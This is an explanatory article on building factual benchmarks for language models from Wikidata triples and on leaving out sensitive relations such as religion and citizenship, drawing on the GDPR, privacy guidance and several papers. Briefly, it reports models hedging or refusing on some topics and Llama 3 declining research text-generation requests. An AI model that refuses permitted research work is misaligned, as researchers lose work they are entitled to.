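# Leaving Religion, Citizenship and Other Sensitive Topics out of AI Benchmarks

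## How a factual benchmark is built from relations

Leaving sensitive topics out of AI benchmarks means removing questions on matters such as religion or citizenship from the data researchers use to test language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers that lets researchers compare models' scores. Many benchmarks of factual knowledge come from databases of short statements about people, places and things, and some of those statements give a named person's faith or nationality. Some benchmark builders keep these statements, while others remove them because they consider the matter private, a model may answer from a stereotype, the question has no single right answer, or models tend to refuse it. Builders can remove a topic at several stages, and what readers can learn from the final score depends on the stage at which they do so.

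### Triples and Wikidata

A triple is a fact written as subject, relation, object, for example (Natalie Portman, country of birth, Israel). The relation is the kind of link between the subject and the object. One relation links many such pairs, so a benchmark builder who picks "country of birth" can produce thousands of questions from it.

The triples usually come from Wikidata, a free database edited by volunteers and hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia. In October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. Each relation has an identifier beginning with P. "Religion or worldview" is P140. Country of citizenship is P27, and its object is a country that recognizes the subject as its citizen. These identifiers are specific to Wikidata; the MaRDI portal, a database for mathematical research, has a relation with the same definition listed as *country of citizenship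 (P597)*. According to Wikipedia's *Equity lists/Nationality* page, P27 had been used 4.8 million times by mid-2024.

Wikidata's editors have applied P140 to mosques, the Torah and Hezbollah as well as to people, so a benchmark can contain questions on religion without asking about any individual's beliefs. Editors can give a relation several objects and add qualifiers, such as the date from which a statement holds, but a triple alone doesn't include those qualifiers. For example, (Muhammad Ali, religion, Islam) is true of the boxer's adult life but doesn't record that he grew up in a Christian home.

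The examples below use that triple for religion and (Natalie Portman, country of citizenship, Israel) for citizenship. Portman is also a citizen of the United States, so there is a second triple, (Natalie Portman, country of citizenship, United States).

### The LAMA probe

Tests of this kind go back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which measured how much a language model had picked up from its training text without further training for the task. Its test, LAMA, turns a triple into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the gap, and the fact counts as known if the right word comes first.

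The part of LAMA that later researchers used most has 41 Wikidata relations with at most 1,000 facts each. The best model of the time, Google's BERT-large, got 32.3% of the facts right on average. Always answering with the most frequent object of each relation would have scored 22.0%, so much of BERT-large's score could be matched using no information about the subjects.

LAMA had exclusions from the start, for technical reasons. Petroni and colleagues used three of the five relations in one of their smaller sources and dropped the other two, because most of the answers ran to more than one token. (A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, either a whole word or a fragment of one.)

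### From triple to score

The models tested in LAMA are tiny by present standards, and later builders replaced most of its methods, but they kept the steps in the same order. *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) and *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024), two successors to LAMA, show this order in detail.

**Choosing relations.** Kalo and Fichtel started from 1,493 Wikidata relations whose facts they could match to the text of the English Wikipedia, and ended with 234. They removed twelve by hand. They dropped mass and length because a number means little without its unit, and "significant event" because nobody can interpret it without qualifiers. Others, such as diplomatic relations between countries, had too few facts. Wiland and colleagues cut the 234 to 78 and then to 60, partly to avoid facts that change and lists that are incomplete. This is the first stage at which a topic can drop out,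 and removal here is the most thorough. If a builder removes P140 (religion), the benchmark loses the question about Ali and every other question about anybody's religion. KAMEL includes both P140 and P27 (citizenship).

**Sampling subjects.** For each relation, Kalo and Fichtel drew 1,400 questions at random and set 200 of them aside for the test. Most people with a Wikidata entry are not famous, so a random draw yields mostly obscure subjects. Wiland and colleagues preferred subjects with Wikipedia pages in several languages, and for the smaller version of BEAR they removed subjects whose pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023. A random draw would probably miss both Ali and Portman, who would easily pass that threshold.

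At this stage, builders can also delete single questions and keep the relation. Kalo and Fichtel deleted (Kenya national rugby league team, sport, rugby league) because the subject's name contains the answer. A builder worried about privacy could use the same kind of filter to delete questions about living people, which would remove the question about Portman's citizenship but keep the one about Ali's religion.

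**Writing templates.** A template is a sentence or question with a slot for the subject. For religion it might read "[subject] is affiliated with the religious tradition of ___", and for citizenship "Which countries is [subject] a citizen of?" Kalo and Fichtel wrote one question per relation. In their main runs, they put up to ten solved examples from the same relation before each question to show the model the expected format. For example, the question about Portman's citizenship would follow several about other people's citizenship.

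A model's score can depend heavily on how a template is worded. When Wiland and colleagues tested a BERT model on capitals, it scored 63% with "[X] is the capital of [Y]", 65% with "[X] serves as the capital of [Y]", and 20% with "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]". They therefore used three templates for every relation and averaged the results. Petroni and colleagues used one template per relation and treated their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, which seems the right way to read any low score from a single wording.

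The builders of a benchmark have to decide which answers count as correct. LAMA accepted only answers of one token, a rule that can exclude many countries from questions about citizenship. Wiland and colleagues checked the names of 194 member states of the United Nations and found that a single-token test would lose 32% of them for one version of BERT. RoBERTa, a related model, splits 88% of them. This version of BERT splits "Togo" into two tokens, so a single-token test for it could not include a citizen of Togo, although nobody had decided to leave the country out.

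Kalo and Fichtel raised the limit to ten objects per question. They also accept every alternative name that Wikidata holds for each object, so "USA" counts as well as "United States of America". Without the alternative names, their best model's score fell from 17.62% to 16.08%. Questions about religion also need to allow for multiple answers and alternative names. Wikidata has listed four religious affiliations for Bob Marley, including the Latin Church and the Rastafari movement, and the answer "Rastafarianism" is marked correct only if the benchmark accepts that name.

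A list of alternative names does not help when the object itself is missing from Wikidata. Because Wikidata is incomplete, some questions in *MuLan* (2024), a dataset for comparing facts that change with facts that do not, accept only one answer when several are correct. If Portman's entry listed only Israel, a model that answered "United States" would lose the point for a correct answer.

BEAR instead uses a closed list of possible answers for each relation, usually 5 to 25, and each answer must occur equally often. This rule can remove part of a topic. If it were applied to P140, it would keep only the faiths with enough well-known subjects, but the benchmark would still appear to cover religion.

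**Scoring.** KAMEL's scoring compares the model's reply with the accepted set. Precision (P) is the share of the model's answers that are correct, recall (R) is the share of the accepted answers that the model gave, and the two combine into one figure:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If the model answers "Islam" for Ali, precision, recall and F1 are all 1. For Portman, the accepted answers are Israel and the United States. A model that answers only "United States" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of about 0.67.

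To score a model, BEAR fills the template with each answer on the list, producing "Muhammad Ali is affiliated with the religious tradition of Islam", the same sentence with Buddhism, and so on. It then adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of each sentence. The sentence with the highest total counts as the model's choice, and the model earns a point if that sentence is true. Because the model writes no reply, it cannot decline to answer. Benchmarks that use written replies do allow refusals, and a scorer who sets refused questions aside removes them from the result after the model has seen them.

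Kalo and Fichtel average scores within each relation first and then across relations, so religion counts for 1/234 of the total. Wiland and colleagues average over all questions, which gives more weight to relations with more questions. Either way, the overall score doesn't show how a model did on each relation. Kalo and Fichtel's best model, OPT-13b, scored 17.62% overall, but its scores of 31.00% on religion and 46.37% on citizenship appear only in their appendix. If they had published only the overall score, the results for both topics would have been left out even though the benchmark tested them.

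### Other tests on the same triples

LAMA, KAMEL and BEAR all test recall. Researchers have since used the same triples for other purposes, and a decision to drop a relation can carry over to that work.

In tests of knowledge editing, researchers change one fact stored in a trained model without fully retraining it. For example, they might start with (Constantine the Great, religion, Christianity), edit the model to answer "Islam", and then check whether the change held and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. The new answer is deliberately false, so a question about religion tests the edit here, not the model's recall of the true answer.

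Other tests examine whether a model relies on the text it is given or on what it has memorised. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) was an early step. It reused LAMA's questions and measured how the answers changed when a passage was added. In later tests, the passage contradicts the triple. For example, the passage might say that Muhammad Ali was a Hindu, and the researcher records whether the model's answer matches the passage or the memorised fact.

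Multi-step questions chain two or more triples together. Answering "What is the currency of the country of which Natalie Portman is a citizen?" requires finding her country of citizenship (P27) and then that country's currency. Portman is a poor subject for this question because she is a citizen of both Israel and the United States, so the shekel and the dollar are both correct. Citizenship is a convenient first link because it connects a person to a country, whose capital, currency or head of government can be the next step. A builder who removes P27 also loses all the multi-step questions that rely on it.

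### Removing a question and changing a model

Exclusion here means removing a relation or individual questions from an evaluation dataset before anyone scores a model on it. It does not change the model. If Kalo and Fichtel had left P140 and P27 out of KAMEL, OPT-13b's overall score would have been about 17.44% instead of 17.62%. The model would have given the same answer about Ali's religion, with the same probability, but readers would not have known how often such answers were right.

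Filtering training data, unlike leaving a topic out of a benchmark, changes the model, because the developer deletes text before the model learns from it. Wiland and colleagues give an idea of how much training text matters. They tested BioGPT, which has the same design as the general-purpose model GPT-2 but learned from the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers. BioGPT scored 10.8% on BEAR and its large version 13.6%, while two sizes of GPT-2 scored 19.0% and 26.2%. Replacing the whole body of training text is a far bigger change than deleting a single topic, but in both cases the model has less to recall about matters that its training text seldom mentions.

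Developers can also train a model to be less biased, for instance by rewarding it when it declines to infer a person's religion from a surname. This too changes the model, and it may change the answers to questions that no benchmark contains. Leaving a topic out of a benchmark can change a model only indirectly, when developers use benchmark scores to decide what to improve and so overlook the missing topic. Developers also cannot use a benchmark without questions on religion to check whether the training against bias worked.

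## What makes a relation sensitive

Benchmark builders who want to leave out sensitive relations must first decide which relations are sensitive. They could follow data protection law, or ask whether an answer might harm someone, whether people dispute it, or whether safety training has made models more likely to avoid the topic. These definitions cover different sets of relations. For example, data protection law lists religion as sensitive but not citizenship, yet answering a question about a stateless refugee's citizenship can do more harm than answering one about the pope's religion.

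### The legal list

The best-known list is in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*. It covers religious and philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, racial or ethnic origin, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Nobody may process such data unless an exception applies, such as when the person has clearly made the information public. Neither citizenship nor nationality appears on the list or in *Special Category Data*, a summary by Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

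The law can still cover citizenship indirectly, because it applies to data "revealing" ethnic origin as well as data that state it. Most Rohingya, a Muslim minority from Myanmar, are stateless because Myanmar doesn't recognise them as citizens. A record that someone from Myanmar is stateless may therefore reveal that person's ethnicity.

*What is special category data?* (2024), guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, allows a company to keep surnames in a customer database without treating them as data on religion, even though a surname can hint at a person's religion. Surnames become special category data once the company sets out to infer religion from them, or to treat people differently because of the inference, regardless of how confident it is in the inference. On that reasoning, Natalie Portman's birthplace is an ordinary fact in a benchmark unless a researcher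 asks a model to infer her ethnicity from it, in which case the special rules apply.

Researchers who start from the GDPR disagree about nationality. In *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, by Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), law students read 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and marked whatever could identify the applicant. The paper counts nationality as a quasi-identifier, a fact that identifies nobody by itself but may do so when combined with others. For example, gender, birth date and postcode together single out between 63% and 87% of the US population. *Is Your Model Sensitive?*, by Gambarelli, Gangemi and Tripodi (2022), sorts sentences containing personal information by type. It puts nationality and ethnicity under a single label, birthplace under age, and language under its own label. A benchmark builder who copied these labels would treat citizenship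 as a protected trait, unlike one who followed TAB.

A dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models, includes questions about the religion of Muhammad Ali and of the medieval philosopher Avicenna. Neither question raises an issue under Article 9 of the GDPR, because the regulation doesn't apply to the dead.

### Harm to a person

Pilán and colleagues told their annotators to mark an attribute as confidential if disclosing it could harm the person or lead to discrimination. The annotators then had to choose from categories taken from the GDPR, which in practice narrowed the broad definition to the legal list. That list is an imperfect guide to harm. As the ICO points out, a broken leg and a mental illness are both health data, though few people would mind others knowing about a broken leg. The list also omits a person's finances, which can be sensitive.

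Whole groups can fall outside the legal lists too. *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) tests in Ukrainian and English for stereotypes about war veterans and internally displaced people, who have fled their homes but remain in their own country. Bias benchmarks have often taken their categories from lists of legally protected traits, which don't include these two groups, although a veteran can lose a job or a displaced family a flat because of a stereotype.

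Makovska and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how serious the consequences would be if many people believed a stereotype. The claim that veterans receive benefits they don't deserve scored 85, and the claim that they all support the same political party scored 34. Each score is the mean of only two ratings, so small differences mean little, but unlike a list, this method allows for degrees of harm.

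Editors of databases about people also have to decide which relations are sensitive. The MaRDI portal uses the label *property that may violate privacy* for relations that editors should generally not fill in for living people, unless the fact is widely known or the person has openly supplied it. Wikidata flags some relations similarly but, according to American Libraries, sex or gender (P21) is not among them. Yet the Wikimedia Foundation's *Privacy policy*, which covers the people who use its sites, counts gender and date of birth as sensitive when they are attached to a name or another identifier. Neither is on the GDPR's list. Lindsey describes the worries this causes for libraries, archives and museums. More than seventy of these organisations joined a project to add data about people to Wikidata, and had to weigh open access against the wishes of the people described.

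### Disputed answers

Some relations are sensitive because people disagree about the answer. For example, people dispute which country Crimea belongs to, though the question has nothing to do with anyone's private life. Religion can be disputed too, since Mormons call themselves Christians but many other churches say they are not.

Such disputes are often about who has the authority to answer. Under Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy, editors may put a living person in a religious category only if that person has publicly claimed the belief, which makes the person the authority. Under Wikidata's definition of citizenship, the authority is the state, so a man who considers himself a citizen of a country that has struck him off its register would be wrong. A benchmark inherits these rules with the data, and its users may not know that anyone chose them.

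Several correct answers don't amount to a dispute. Nobody needs to deny that Portman is Israeli in order to say that she is American.

### Cautious models

The last definition depends on the model. Developers train models to avoid harmful answers, and a model may then hedge or refuse whenever a question touches on certain topics, whatever the facts. Sensitivity in this sense can change with each new version and may reflect where developers have looked for problems. Makovska and colleagues cite a finding by Ganguli and colleagues that models showed the least bias on topics such as gender and race, which testers trying to provoke bad behaviour had targeted most often. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that developers had concentrated on those topics.

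A benchmark builder has to run some models before applying this definition. The result also depends on the test format, because some formats, such as BEAR's, give a model no way to refuse.

### Seven hard cases

The table applies each definition to the same cases. Its last column gives expectations, which only a test on a particular model could confirm.

| Case | On the legal list? | Risk of harm | Dispute over the answer | Expected caution of models |
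|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pope's religion | Yes, but he has made it public | Very low | None | Low |
| A private person's religion | Yes | High in some places | Rare, though outsiders can seldom check | High |
| A country's official religion | No, it isn't personal data | Low for any one person | Occasional | Low |
| A footballer's citizenship | No | Low | Occasional | Low |
| A stateless person's citizenship | No, but it may reveal ethnic origin | High | Frequent | Uncertain |
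| A person's two citizenships | No | Depends on the two states | None, both answers are right | Low |
| Native language or birthplace as a clue to ethnicity | Yes, if someone uses it to infer ethnicity | Depends on the use | Rare for the fact, frequent for the inference | Low for the fact, high for the inference |

The relation P140 records religion for both a pope and a private person, but the information is more sensitive for the private person. A pope's religion comes with the office and clearly falls under the exception for information that people have made public themselves. A private person may have told nobody their religion, and revealing it could put them in danger where they belong to a persecuted minority.

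Many facts about religion, such as a country's official religion, involve no individual. In GPTKB, a large collection of triples that researchers extracted from OpenAI's model GPT-4.1, the relation *religiousInfluence* links the Saman dance of Indonesia to Islam and Burmese architecture to Hinduism. But a sample of the relation's 138 triples also includes one that links the writer Alan Watts to Zen, so a benchmark builder who wanted to exclude only the triples about people would have to check each subject.

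Disclosing a footballer's citizenship is usually harmless, since national team players must hold the country's nationality and the public already knows it. The risk of disclosing a second citizenship depends on the law. Some states withdraw citizenship from people who acquire another, so publishing a list of a person's citizenships could lead to them losing one.

None of the definitions was made to handle statelessness. No country recognises a stateless person as a citizen, so a triple of the form (person, country of citizenship, country) has no country to use as its object. A benchmark that draws its questions from such triples will contain no stateless people, even if its builder considers citizenship safe and leaves P27 in.

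### People and groups

One of the judgments in the collection by Pilán and colleagues concerns Harry Shindler, a British man who retired to Italy and lost his right to vote in British elections. The text mentions "his wife, an Italian national". The version with identifying details removed omits the word "Italian", which could help a reader find Shindler. It keeps a sentence about the voting rights of British citizens overseas, which describes a rule for a large group and identifies nobody.

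Benchmarks also differ in whether they contain data about real people. The triple (Natalie Portman, country of citizenship, Israel) does. WarBias, which consists of 1,007 sets of three sentences and 240 multiple-choice questions in each language, does not. One question describes two invented people who rented furnished flats, one of them internally displaced, and asks who damaged the furniture. When the text gives no evidence, the right answer is that there is not enough information. Makovska and colleagues state that their dataset is about sensitive group attributes, such as displacement, disability and gender, but "contains no data *of* any person".

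Personal data law therefore does not apply to the questions in WarBias. Harm is still a concern, because the dataset contains accusations of fraud, crime and disloyalty, and Makovska and colleagues warn that veterans and displaced people may find it distressing to read. But privacy is not a good reason for a benchmark builder to remove group questions, because they include no one whose privacy needs protection.

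A statement about a group can also reveal something about an individual when the group is small or uniform. Pilán and colleagues describe a set of anonymous court cases in which everyone of a certain nationality received the same verdict. A reader who knows that a particular person of that nationality is in the set then knows that person's verdict. Wikipedia's policy leaves statements about groups to case-by-case judgment, because a harmful claim about a very small group may be impossible to separate from a claim about its members.

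Annotators also find the boundary hard to draw. Gambarelli and colleagues asked four people to sort 100 sentences into sensitive and non-sensitive. Their agreement was 0.73, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 when three people sorted sentences into five types of personal information. Some of the sentences annotators disagreed on contained personal details about people who could not be identified, often an unspecified group.

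### What GPT-4.1 recorded about people

GPTKB gives some indication of how often these traits appear in what a model has learned. Its makers asked GPT-4.1 for triples about a starting subject, then about every new name in the answers, until they had about 100 million triples on 6.1 million subjects. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, searched the result for sensitive relations. They found that, among 1,200,692 people, GPTKB listed a religion for 81,675 (6.8%), an ethnicity for 49,799, a sexual orientation for 4,594 (0.4%) and a disability for 1,273.

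Ghosh and colleagues did not search for nationality, which was among the ten most frequent relations, with about 1.24 million triples. The GDPR's list also leaves nationality out, but the labels that Gambarelli and colleagues used include it. The search also relied on keywords. Its keyword for faith was "religion", which doesn't match a relation named *religiousInfluence*, so it would have missed the link between Alan Watts and Zen.

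According to Ghosh and colleagues, the sensitive traits appear mainly when they relate to why a person is well known. The people listed with a religion include many bishops, rabbis, monks and priests, those with a disability include Paralympic athletes, and those with a sexual orientation include activists and celebrities who support gay rights. They give examples but don't say how many of the 81,675 people fit this pattern.

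Wikipedia's policy may be part of the explanation. It allows a living person's religion or sexual orientation in categories and summary boxes only if the person has declared it and it matters to their public life, and GPT-4.1 very probably learned from Wikipedia. The method may contribute too, because a model that has to list facts about a rabbi will mention Judaism but may leave out a chemist's faith. OpenAI could also have filtered the training data or trained the model to hold back. The audit can't separate these explanations because OpenAI hasn't published the training data.

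Whatever the cause, the pattern suggests that sensitivity depends on both the relation and the subject, so the choice of subjects matters. Disclosing the religion of a bishop's neighbour may be dangerous, even though the bishop's own religion is an ordinary fact. A random sample like KAMEL's may include many people whose faith is unrelated to any public role, while favouring well-known subjects, as BEAR does, would select more people whose faith is already public. Fame is only a rough guide, however, since a famous actor's religion may be as private as anyone else's.

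Ghosh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1's knowledge is "virtually without any sensitive content". This is true only if context decides what counts as sensitive. By the GDPR's list, a collection that records the religion of 81,675 people has a lot of sensitive content, even if most of them announced their faith themselves.

The entries may also be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues had another model check a sample of GPTKB's triples against web search results, and it marked 19.3% of those about persons as false. They did not report a separate error rate for religion or sexual orientation. If the rate for religion were similar, GPTKB would assign thousands of people a faith they don't hold. The large share of clergy on the list would not protect those people.

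## What benchmark builders keep, drop and say about it

Benchmark builders pick a few dozen relations from a database that has thousands, so most topics are missing from any one benchmark. The absence of religion or citizenship is therefore weak evidence that anyone thought the topic too sensitive. To find out why it is missing, a reader has to compare the list of relations with the builders' stated reason for choosing them, and sometimes that reason doesn't explain the list.

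### Citizenship and religion in three Wikidata benchmarks

Three recent datasets drawn from Wikidata all include citizenship (P27), but only one of them also includes religion (P140).

*How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces MisBench, a benchmark that tests how easily false texts mislead language models. The researchers turned subject-relation-object triples into questions such as "Which religion is [subject] affiliated with?" and had a language model write passages supporting a wrong answer. Each question comes with 18 passages, which combine three types of falsehood with six styles, such as a news report or a blog post. A question about Muhammad Ali's religion would come with 18 passages that assign him a different faith. MisBench also covers political party, spouse and place of detention. At least two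 of its relations, religion and party, fall under the GDPR's special categories when the subject is a living person.

Peng and colleagues chose 82 relations by hand, looking for common ones with "clear and informative semantics". Religion evidently met that standard. They don't list the relations that failed it.

A year earlier, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had built a similar test, *CONFLICTBANK*, to study what models do when a text contradicts what they have memorised. Its list of relations includes citizenship but not religion or political party. They say they focused on the 100 most frequent relations in Wikidata, but their table of question templates has only about 70 and lacks such ordinary ones as a country's capital (P36) and the country in which a place lies (P17). P17 must be among the most frequent relations in Wikidata, so frequency alone can't have produced the list.

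Su and colleagues probably did not leave religion out from caution. Capitals are missing too, and someone removing delicate topics would have had no reason to remove those, but would probably have removed spouses and places of detention, which they kept. A technical step, perhaps one of the later quality checks, is a more likely explanation.

MisBench probably began as a copy of this list. Many of its templates match those of Su and colleagues word for word, including the repeated verb in "Which sports team does [subject] represent or represent?" Only MisBench includes capitals, countries, parties and religion. If Peng and colleagues did start from the older list, they put religion back and commented on it as little as Su and colleagues had on leaving it out.

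Citizenship is the most frequent relation in the third dataset. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a model connect the two steps of a question such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?" Their 82,020 questions, each available in five languages, use 29 relations. Citizenship is the first step in 10,468 questions and the second step in 8,908. The relations also include mother, father and spouse, but not religion.

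Kim and colleagues give no reason for this selection, which may come from the dataset by Biran and colleagues that they extended. Convenience would explain much of it, since a country connects to many more facts than a religion does.

Benchmarks that keep a relation may still drop some of its facts. Su and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both allow only one triple for each combination of subject and relation, so they can keep only one of Natalie Portman's two citizenships. Su and colleagues describe this rule as a way to remove "overlapping and contradictory knowledge", although her two citizenships don't contradict each other. The rule can also cause errors when the teams create false claims by replacing a triple's object with another of the same type. If the remaining triple has Israel as its object, the replacement could be the United States, and the benchmark would then treat a true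 statement about Portman as misinformation.

### Religion in the "bias" group

Another widely reused dataset has questions on religion of a different kind. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, wanted to know how a model gets from a subject to an object, for instance from Miles Davis to the trumpet. Inside the model, the subject takes the form of a long list of numbers, s. They tested whether a simple formula could turn s into the model's internal representation of the answer:

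LRE(s) = W × s + b

W is a grid of numbers and b is a list of numbers. Both stay the same for every subject of a relation, so one formula should give the right instrument for any musician. LRE stands for "linear relational embedding", and later researchers also use the name for the dataset.

To try this out, Hernandez and colleagues compiled 47 relations with about 11,000 examples and sorted them into four groups: 26 factual relations, 8 commonsense, 6 linguistic and 7 that they labelled "bias". The bias group is small, with 213 examples. It links:

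- names to a religion (31 examples), a birthplace (31) and a gender (19);
- occupations to an age (45) and a gender (19);
- university degrees (38) and personal characteristics (30) to a gender.

Unlike Wikidata's P140, "name religion" takes a name as its subject, not a particular person. The expected answer is therefore an association that many people share, and it may be wrong for a given person with that name. The relation tests for name-based guesses, which are answers a model infers from how a name looks without recalling anything about the person. A "correct" answer only means that the model makes the same association as the dataset. The model GPT-J did so for 17 of the 31 names on average, with eight of the other names included in the prompt as solved examples.

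The factual group doesn't include religion or citizenship. It does include the native language of 919 people, which can be a clue to their ethnicity. Hernandez and colleagues don't explain how they chose between the groups, but judging by the lists, they seem to have consistently treated facts about known individuals as factual and guesses based on a name or an occupation as bias. Britain's data protection regulator similarly distinguishes between storing a surname and inferring a religion from it.

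They took most of the factual relations from CounterFact, a dataset for testing knowledge editing, and the rest from Wikidata. They wrote the bias relations themselves. In their ethics statement, they don't discuss whether to ask such questions, and they mention bias only to say that the method could reveal a model's internal biases and might help reduce them.

### Two ways of reusing the dataset

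A group label makes it easy for later researchers to drop the whole group. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used the 47 relations to study distraction. It found that a language model gives a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. If "Japan is in Asia" comes before a question about which continent Greece is in, the model becomes more likely to answer "Asia".

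They ran this test on 15 relations, 10 factual and 5 commonsense. According to an appendix, they left out some relations, such as the archenemies of superheroes, because these were too obscure for the models. They left out some in the linguistic and bias groups because these were "not particularly relevant to the LM distraction setting".

These reasons explain only some of the omissions. Niu and colleagues write that "some" linguistic and bias relations were irrelevant, but they left out all 13. They also left out every relation about individual people, including parents, occupation and native language. Obscurity doesn't explain why they dropped native language. Hernandez and colleagues had found that GPT-2 XL, the oldest of the five models in the distraction study, could complete about 697 of the 919 native-language examples.

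The main text doesn't mention this selection. Niu and colleagues describe their figures there as averages "across all LRE relations", so a reader who knows the dataset and skips the appendix would assume that the result covers all 47 relations, including religion. The appendix is also inconsistent. Its table of selected relations has 15 entries, but the detailed results cover a sixteenth, the country in which a city lies.

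Religion fits the study's question well. A model that has just read about a Buddhist might become more likely to call the next person a Buddhist too, which would matter in any system that answers questions from a stack of documents. Since random words had an effect, the names of religions probably would as well, but the 15 relations can't show how large that effect would be. Difficulty of measurement, rather than irrelevance, would be a sound reason to leave religion out, because the experiment compares the probability of a distracting word with that of the correct one, and "name religion" has no correct answer in the usual sense.

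Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, reused the same dataset and kept all 47 relations. They applied the formula for one relation to the subjects of another. A formula for guessing gender from an occupation worked about as well on university degrees and personal characteristics, giving the expected answer in around 65% of cases. They concluded that these formulas pick out broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than one exact relation. For example, they say that guessing a birthplace from a name and naming a city's country both rely on the property "country".

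Some of their clearest evidence comes from the bias group. If they had dropped it, they would have lost the gender examples and the link between a stereotyped guess and a geographical fact.

In a closing section on broader impact, Christ and colleagues name gender, nationality and religion as properties that someone could isolate with their method, and they warn of "articulation of sensitive attributes without consent". They treat this as a risk in how others might use the method, and they kept the questions.

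### The reasons builders give

The table sorts the six works' reasons for choosing or dropping relations into five categories: ethics (a question may harm someone), measurement (the score would be hard to interpret), refusals (models decline to answer), relevance (the topic is unrelated to the study), and no reason given.

| Work | Citizenship | Religion | Reason for the choice of relations | Kind | Where it appears |
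|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Common relations with a clear meaning | Measurement | Main text |
| Su and colleagues | Yes | No | Frequency in Wikidata | Measurement | Main text |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | No | None | None given | – |
| Hernandez and colleagues | No | Only as a guess from a name | None | None given | – |
| Niu and colleagues | No | No | Some relations obscure, others off the topic | Measurement and relevance | Appendix |
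| Christ and colleagues | Not among the original 47 | Only as a guess from a name, in the original 47 | Added relations that overlap in meaning | Relevance | Main text |

The table lists no ethical reasons. Six works are too few to show how often builders remove relations on ethical grounds, but they show that religion can be missing for reasons unrelated to its sensitivity.

The table leaves out refusals because they affected single items, not whole relations. Su and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both used Llama 3 70B to write their passages, and both deleted any text in which it refused, which they identified by phrases such as "I can't". Su and colleagues requested about 2.86 million texts of each type, and this step removed 6.1% of the texts supporting true claims, 9.1% of those supporting plain falsehoods and 11.4% of those supporting false claims set in the future. Peng and colleagues'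 published figures don't list refusals separately.

Su and colleagues attribute the refusals to a lack of knowledge, while Peng and colleagues attribute them to a conflict between the requested text and the model's knowledge. The topic could also play a part, because a model might treat a request to invent evidence that a living person has changed religion or citizenship as a request for defamation. The published totals can't settle this because they don't show how many texts each relation lost. Citizenship is on both lists, but a reader can't tell whether it lost more texts than, say, sports teams.

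Kim and colleagues also removed individual questions for a measurement reason, which they explain in detail. They kept a question for a given model and language only if the model could answer each of the two steps separately. They also asked incomplete versions, such as "What is the capital of Stephen Harper?", and dropped the question if the model still got the answer, since it could then succeed without working through both steps. In English, this left 10,059 of the 82,020 questions for Llama 3.1 70B and 4,101 for Qwen 2.5 72B. The rule is clear and the paper gives counts for every language, but again it doesn't break them down by relation, so readers can't see how many questions were dropped because the model didn't know a person's citizenship or wouldn't state it.

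The word "sensitive" can make these reasons hard to tell apart. Christ and colleagues use it for attributes that someone might reveal without consent. Su and colleagues write that models are "more sensitive" to some kinds of conflict, meaning only that the models are more easily swayed. If a builder writes only "we removed sensitive relations", the reason could be privacy, disputed answers or refusals, and each would call for removing different questions. A privacy rule would remove questions about living people such as Portman, while a rule against disputed answers would keep the questions about both her and Ali. The questions removed under a rule based on refusals would depend on which model the builder tried first.

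### What a reader needs in order to judge an exclusion

Benchmark builders should at least list what they removed. A list of what they kept is enough only if readers also know what they started with. Niu and colleagues started with 47 published relations, so readers can work out which 32 are missing. Peng and colleagues started with all of Wikidata, and their list of 82 relations doesn't show whether they considered and rejected a relation such as sexual orientation or never looked at it.

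A builder should report the size of an exclusion as a share of both examples and relations, because either figure alone can mislead. The bias group makes up under 2% of the examples that Hernandez and colleagues collected, but 15% of their relations. Dropping it would barely change an average over all examples but could noticeably shift an average over relations.

The rule should be precise enough that someone else could apply it and get the same list. "Clear and informative semantics" isn't precise enough, because two careful readers could disagree about whether P140, which covers mosques as well as people, has a clear meaning. "The 100 most frequent relations" is precise, but applying it gives a different list from the one Su and colleagues published.

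If the rule calls for judgement, readers also need to know who applied it and whether anyone checked the result. Both teams checked their generated texts. Peng and colleagues had three annotators rate whether the false passages supported the false claims and contradicted the evidence, and reported average agreement rates of 94% to 95%. Su and colleagues asked five volunteers to check samples of 200. Peng and colleagues also chose the 82 relations in MisBench by hand, but they report no agreement rate for that choice, even though one decision at that stage can add or remove thousands of questions.

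Finally, the builder should say which conclusions the exclusion rules out. Niu and colleagues discuss several limits of their study, including the size of the models and their reliance on a single dataset, but don't mention the missing relations. Kim and colleagues discuss which languages they cover, but not which topics. Christ and colleagues come closest, saying that their relations are "a small and biased subset" of those in human knowledge. That is true of every benchmark, so it doesn't help a reader judge whether a result holds for religion.

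All of this can be reported briefly. If Kalo and Fichtel had dropped religion from their benchmark KAMEL, they could have written that they removed one of its 234 relations, P140 (religion), along with its 200 test questions, because the answers might expose living people. They could have added that they both reviewed the decision and that, without P140, the overall score doesn't measure how well a model knows people's religions.

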